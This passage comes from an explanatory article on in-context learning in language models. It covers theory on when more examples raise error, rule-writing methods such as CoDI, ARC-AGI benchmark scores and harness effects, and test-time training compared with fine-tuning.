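| Examples | Query slope 4 | Query slope 3 | Query slope 2 | Query slope 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 9 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 8.2 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

When the query has a slope of 4, the same as the examples, all of the error comes from having too few examples, and it disappears as the prompt grows. When the query has a slope of 3, more examples still reduce the error, but it can't fall below 1, the squared difference between the two slopes.

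With a query slope of 1, each additional example makes the expected answer worse. Ridge regression starts from a slope of 0, which is closer to 1 than the examples' slope of 4 is. Its error rises because it correctly learns the examples' rule.

The turning point is a query slope half as large as the examples' slope. Nguyen and colleagues prove that the same threshold holds for many coefficients when the inputs vary equally in every direction. Let κ be the length of the query's list of coefficients divided by the length of the examples' list, and θ the angle between the two. More examples reduce the error if

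κ cos θ > 1/2

and increase it if κ cos θ is smaller. For two lists of the same length, the threshold is an angle of 60°. The amount of label noise affects how fast the error changes but not whether it rises or falls.

They also tested the prediction on a small eight-layer transformer, which they trained on about a million linear rules with 32 coefficients each. The examples in each test prompt followed one linear rule, and the researchers scored the transformer's answer to the query against another. Its errors closely matched the theory. Longer prompts helped when the two rules were similar and hurt when they were very different.

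If some inputs vary more than others, adding examples can lower the error at some prompt lengths and raise it at others. The method learns the effects of high-variance inputs first. If only the low-variance inputs have different effects in the query's rule, the error can fall at first and then rise as examples are added. If the effects of the high-variance inputs have changed, the error can rise first and fall later. In this second case, a transformer trained on inputs with equal variances showed a much higher peak in error than the theory predicts for ordinary ridge regression, but one trained on inputs with unequal variances avoided the peak.

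The reasoning applies to language models more reliably than the numbers do. A language model without examples doesn't answer 0, and nobody can measure the angle between two ways of classifying complaints. But the model still starts from the answer it would give without examples, and examples that follow the wrong rule can pull it away from a better answer. If a phone company labels complaints about delivery as "urgent" and an airline reserves that label for safety, more of the phone company's examples would teach the model more precisely a rule that is wrong for the airline.

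Evidence that this happens in practice is still indirect. Nguyen and colleagues mention the decline on MATH but don't test whether a change of rule caused it. Accuracy can also fall because a prompt is longer than those in training, or because the model becomes more confident in a familiar rule that the examples don't follow.

Testing a model on both held-out labelled examples from the prompt's source and a few labelled queries from the new source can show whether it needs more examples. If accuracy on both sets improves as the prompt grows, the model probably had too few examples. If accuracy improves only on the held-out examples, adding more from the same source won't help with the new queries. The rule linking inputs to labels may have changed, or the model may be unable to apply the right rule to the new inputs. Checking whether the same inputs would receive the same labels in both sources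 can separate these causes.

A larger model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Large models gained the most from reasoning examples from other domains, where the examples were correct and some of the reasoning applied to the query. But they also followed flipped labels more closely than small models did, so they may be more easily misled when the examples follow a rule that is wrong for the query.

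## Can instructions, reasoning or retraining overcome the limit?

In the function experiments, a transformer had to answer in a single pass using only the examples. Users of language models can also state the rule in the prompt, ask the model to reason in writing before it answers, let it run code, or train it further. Some of these options help a model find the rule, while others help it apply a rule that it couldn't apply in one pass.

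### Telling the model the rule

Examples often fit more than one rule, and an instruction can specify which one is meant. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* illustrates this with a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks about the United States. The answer is Washington if the rule is "capital city" and New York if it is "largest city". Naming the rule would remove the ambiguity, as would adding examples such as Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, where the largest city is not the capital.

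In the paper, less ambiguous examples improved accuracy on a task that asks for a sport associated with each country. A Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters was right 16% of the time with eight examples that fitted several rules, and 56% of the time with eight that pointed to a single rule. A model with 235 billion parameters improved from 20% to 60%, so the choice of examples mattered far more than model size.

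An instruction can itself be unfamiliar. The paper's theory treats in-context learning as a Bayesian choice from a finite list of tasks, each with some probability in training. In this theory, an instruction is "unsupported" for a task if training never paired the two, however common the words are. For example, some speakers of Indian English use "revert" to mean "reply", but in a model's code training data the word mostly means "undo".

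Taken literally, Bayes' rule can't handle this case. If an instruction has zero probability under the right task, it rules that task out, and no number of examples can bring it back. The paper therefore replaces the zero with a finite penalty, which it gets by extending the model's scores smoothly from a familiar instruction to the unfamiliar one. If one instruction governs the whole prompt, the error is then at most

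βe^(−αN) + ε

where N is the number of examples and α measures how well each example separates the right task from its closest rival. The penalty is part of β, which doesn't grow with N. The last term, ε, is the gap between the real model and the Bayesian ideal.

Suppose two tasks start out equally likely. Each example favours the right task by a factor of 3, but the instruction favours the wrong one by a factor of 100. Four examples favour the right task by only 81 to 1, which is too little to outweigh the instruction, but a fifth raises this to 243 to 1, which is enough. If every example comes with a different misleading instruction of the same strength, however, each pair multiplies the odds for the right task by 3/100, so a longer prompt makes the answer worse.

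The finite penalty is an assumption, because training doesn't determine how a model scores a pairing that never occurred. The theorem also can't guarantee that ε is small for a real language model.

The researchers tested for the predicted difference by giving the larger Qwen3 model three-digit additions with the wrong symbol. When every example used × for addition, the probabilities of the correct digits changed a lot at first and then settled as the prompt grew towards 50 examples. When each example used ×, / or − at random, the probabilities kept fluctuating. This fits the theory, but the test used a single query, and a probability can settle without being high.

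### Splitting a new task into familiar steps

An instruction can help the Bayesian predictor find a task on its list, but neither instructions nor examples can add a task to that list. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* proposes a way around this for tasks made up of several familiar steps. The model carries out one step at a time, so it only has to recognise the next step rather than the whole task.

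The paper's example is seven-digit addition for a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that the researchers had trained to add numbers of up to six digits. To add 1,234,567 and 2,345,678, a model can add the first six digits of each number to get 358,023 and the last digits to get 15. It can then multiply 358,023 by 10 and add 15 to get 3,580,245.

According to the paper's theorem, the error on the whole task is at most the sum of the errors on its steps. Ten steps with 1% error each therefore give at most 10% error, but a single step that the model can't do reliably can ruin the result.

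The theorem makes the demanding assumption that someone supplies the plan and that the examples show the intermediate results. In Yadlowsky and colleagues' test on the sum of a line and a cosine, each example showed only the total. If each had also shown the values of the line and the cosine, the model could have predicted both with abilities it already had, and then would only have had to add them. The hard part of the task is working out those values from the total, which the theorem assumes has already been done.

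A task is wholly new in this sense if every plan for it contains at least one unfamiliar step. In principle, few tasks may be wholly new to a language model, because it can already add, compare and copy, and a long enough chain of such operations can follow any rule that a computer can. The difficulty is finding the plan and carrying it out without mistakes. If each step succeeds 99% of the time and nothing corrects the errors, a chain of 100 steps succeeds about 37% of the time.

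The experiment on addition gives the theory little independent support. A plan made of familiar operations produced steadier probabilities from step to step than a second plan did. The second plan also did worse than answering directly. But it required repeated seven-digit additions, and the model couldn't reliably do even one. The researchers had also given the model 10,000 extra training examples for each operation in the first plan.

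### Writing down a rule before answering

A model can also write its own plan. *Cognitively Decoupled Meta-Induction for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes CoDI, a method for training language models to do this. (This is a different group from the one that tested transformers on quadratic labels.) CoDI is meant to stop models from answering a query by finding the most similar example and reusing its label.

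CoDI uses two copies of a language model. The first receives the examples but not the query, and writes a rule, a procedure of three to six steps, and a note on where the rule applies. The second receives this text and the query, but not the examples. Because the first copy never receives the query, it can't tailor the rule to that query.

The first copy begins by imitating strategies written by Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model. Reinforcement learning then improves its rules without anyone having to supply the correct ones. The first copy writes several candidate rules for each task, and the second copy, whose weights stay fixed, tries to answer queries with each of them. A candidate earns a reward if it raises accuracy above a running average for that task, and a larger reward if the answers are also confident.

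The table shows accuracy on task types that CoDI's training left out. In the untrained version, the model writes a rule before seeing the query but was not trained to do so.

| Model | Examples only | Rule first, untrained | CoDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.0% | 28.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3% | 38.3% | 63.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 23.0% | 48.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.0% | 78.7% | not trained |
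| GPT-5 | 73.7% | 61.7% | not trained |

Without training, writing the rule first lowered accuracy for every model, including GPT-5. With training, it beat ordinary prompting for all three open models.

The untrained models may have lost accuracy partly because the second copy couldn't see the examples, which also show the form of the answer. An answer counted as correct only if it matched exactly. Removing the procedure from CoDI's text cut accuracy to 2.7%. Even guessing should have done better than that, because some of the test tasks ask only whether a statement is true or false. The procedure had probably told the second copy how to write its answers.

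The quality of the rule still matters. With the second copy fixed as Qwen3-4B, rules written by an untrained model of 1.7 billion parameters led to 12% accuracy, those by an untrained model of 32 billion to 57%, and those by the trained model of 4 billion to 62%. Training also made the rules less dependent on any one example. When the model rewrote a rule with one of the three examples removed, the rule's meaning changed about a quarter as much as before training. This is probably not just because the rules became vaguer, since vaguer rules would be unlikely to raise accuracy.

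In one case, the model had to decide whether a series of moves returns to its starting point. The answer to all three examples was "yes", but the query ended two steps north and two steps east of the start. With ordinary prompting, Qwen3-4B matched the query to the most similar example and answered "yes". CoDI's rule, to track the position after each move, gave the correct answer, "no". The three examples also fit the rule "always answer yes", but the model could choose the right rule because the question named the goal and tracking a position was already familiar.

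The study's test tasks were "out-of-distribution" only in the sense that they were new to CoDI's training. They came from BIG-Bench, a public collection older than the models, and include elementary mathematics and logical expressions, which appear in the original training data of any recent language model. CoDI is therefore good evidence that models can learn to find and apply familiar rules more reliably, but much weaker evidence that they can learn a new kind of rule.

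Better instructions alone also produced much of the gain. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tasks from the same collection, CoDI raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 35.6% to 82.2%. GEPA, which uses another language model to revise the prompt without changing the weights, reached 79.6%. CoDI had a larger lead on the tasks in the table above, where GEPA reached 56.9%.

### Checking the rule against the examples

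CoDI writes a rule and applies it, but a model can also test a rule before relying on it. Suppose a prompt contains these examples:

```
0 → 0.5
0.5 → 0
1 → 1.5
```

The rule y = x + 0.5 fits the first and last examples but predicts 1 for the middle one, where the label is 0. A model that checks the rule against every example can reject it and try another, but a transformer that answers in one pass cannot.

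A model can check a rule more reliably with code. It can write a program for the rule, run it on the example inputs, compare the results with the labels and revise the program. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of process a refinement loop and describes it as the defining theme of the 2025 competition on abstract puzzles.

Code can also avoid some of the numerical failures of small transformers. A standard regression routine fits a linear rule even when the inputs are three times their ordinary size, so the model only has to choose the form of the rule and pass the numbers to the routine. This is much like the transformer with built-in ridge regression, except that the model can choose a different routine for each prompt.

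Checking against the examples can't show which rule is correct when several rules fit them all. The labels above follow y = x + 0.5cos(2πx), but y = 4x² − 3x + 0.5 also fits them exactly. For an input of 0.25, the first rule gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.

### Progress on ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI benchmarks test whether systems can work out unstated rules. ARC-AGI-2 is close to the set-up of in-context learning, because each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that share a rule, and the system must produce the output for a new grid. Unlike the small transformers, the system can reason in writing before it answers.

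ARC-AGI-3 instead puts the system in a series of simple games without explaining the controls or the goal, so the system has to discover the rules by acting. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmarks, describes the earlier versions as passive in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* because they do not require this. ARC Prize reports the following results on puzzles and games that it does not publish.

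| System | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Best verified commercial model, December 2025 | 37.6% | |
| Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | | 0.18% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic), July 2026 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI), September 2026 | | 62.7% |

The December 2025 ARC-AGI-2 result comes from ARC Prize's review of that year's competition. The other scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC-AGI-3 scores also depend on how many actions a system takes, so a low score can reflect inefficient play as well as unsolved levels.

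The analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 found three common failures. The models identified what an action did but didn't turn it into a general rule, mistook an unfamiliar game for one from their training, and finished levels without learning how the game worked. Mistaking one game for another resembles how small transformers treated quadratic labels as linear, although replays can't show whether the cause is the same.

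GPT-6 Astra's result depends heavily on the harness, the software that controls what information a model receives and retains between moves. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations.

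Astra's harness let it keep more of its own earlier work but didn't supply the rules of the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in treating the higher score as a product of the software. OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores* reports a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The original harness discarded the oldest messages once a conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model could lose what it had learned about a game. A low score under such conditions is weak evidence that a model can't infer rules.

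Memory also seems to have mattered more than the amount of reasoning. On the Standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on the reasoning setting. When it could keep its earlier work, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including the one with no reasoning effort.

### New rules or familiar puzzles?

These gains may mean that language models have become able to infer new rules, or that their training now covers puzzles of this kind. If the second explanation is right, the gains give little reason to expect success on a different kind of task.

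Since the test puzzles are unpublished, models can't easily have memorised the solutions. But ARC Prize publishes many puzzles in the same format, including 120 from ARC-AGI-2 and 25 games from ARC-AGI-3, and developers can train models on these or generate similar ones. A hidden puzzle could then be new to a model but still of a type it was trained on.

Astra's notes are the best evidence for the first reading. For each game, Astra used its own shorthand to record the positions of objects, the effects of controls and the order of planned actions. In a separate test that allowed code, it wrote programs for a maze game with guards and moving patrols. It began with navigation, added rules for combat and patrols, and used another program to compare its predictions with what happened. A model that had only memorised similar games would not need to revise its rules in this way.

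Even so, the parts of these games are familiar by design. ARC Prize limits them to "core knowledge priors", basic ideas such as objects and movement that people need no special training to use. Mazes, guards and rotating parts are also common in games and code. Astra's success therefore looks more like combining known parts in a new way than learning a wholly new kind of rule, though that is still more than the transformer trained on lines and cosines could do.

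The two readings are also compatible. Training on many puzzles could teach a model a general procedure of proposing a rule, testing it and revising it. This procedure would work for any rule the model can express and check, just as least squares works for any linear rule. The model would then succeed because of its training, even though the particular rules were not in the training data.

A new format better tests how widely such a procedure applies, as long as models take the test before developers can train for it. Claude Opus 5 solved most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles but scored only 30.2% on the games in ARC-AGI-3, so its skill with grids carried over only partly. The games also require exploration, planning and a good memory of earlier moves, and any of these could explain the gap. ARC Prize doesn't consider Astra's result proof of AGI, because most real situations lack the games' fixed rules and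 clear goals.

The highest ARC-AGI-3 scores outside ARC Prize's own tests deserve more caution. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a system called Tycho as scoring 100% on the public games. Tycho can test rules by building a working model of a game in code and trying to prove it wrong. But its developers reported the score themselves, and anyone can study the public games in advance.

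### Changing the weights

Further training can also extend what a model can do, because it changes which prompts the training data covers. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz's lemma implies that enough training on sums of lines and cosines should bring a flexible transformer close to the right predictions for such sums. But this works only if someone knows in advance which kind of task will come up and has data for it.

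Test-time training avoids this by using the examples in the prompt as training data. If a puzzle has four examples, the method hides the output of one and trains the model to predict it from the other three, then repeats this for each of the others. The model then answers the real query with the updated weights, and the changes are usually discarded before the next puzzle. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Abstract Reasoning* (Akyürek, Damani and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to the original ARC puzzles and created extra practice puzzles by transforming the grids.

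By 2025, top entries in the ARC Prize competition were using test-time training. The best score that year was 24% on ARC-AGI-2, at about $0.20 per puzzle, according to Chollet and colleagues and ARC Prize. The method makes better use of a few examples, but it can't add information that they lack. If two rules fit all the examples, both also fit every practice task built from them.

A model does not always learn more from fine-tuning than from a prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, using the same new information for both. Overall, models generalised more flexibly when the information was in the prompt. For example, they were better at reversing a stated relation. Adding a model's in-context inferences to the training data improved fine-tuning. These tests mostly concern facts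 and relations in text, so they are weaker evidence about rules that a model must infer from input-output pairs.

In a later comparison on such rules in CoDI, Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with MetaICL, an older method that updates the weights on many tasks without having the model state a rule. Accuracy on the left-out tasks fell from 53.3% to 28.7%. They conclude that training across tasks isn't enough by itself, but the same training also cut accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 63.1% to 16.8%. It seems to have damaged the model's general abilities, so the result can't show what a better version of such training would achieve.

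The CoDI-trained model scored 55.6% on the left-out tasks when it answered ordinary prompts without first writing a rule. That was only about 2 points more than before training and 7 points less than when it wrote the rule first. The training helped mainly when the model also wrote a rule.
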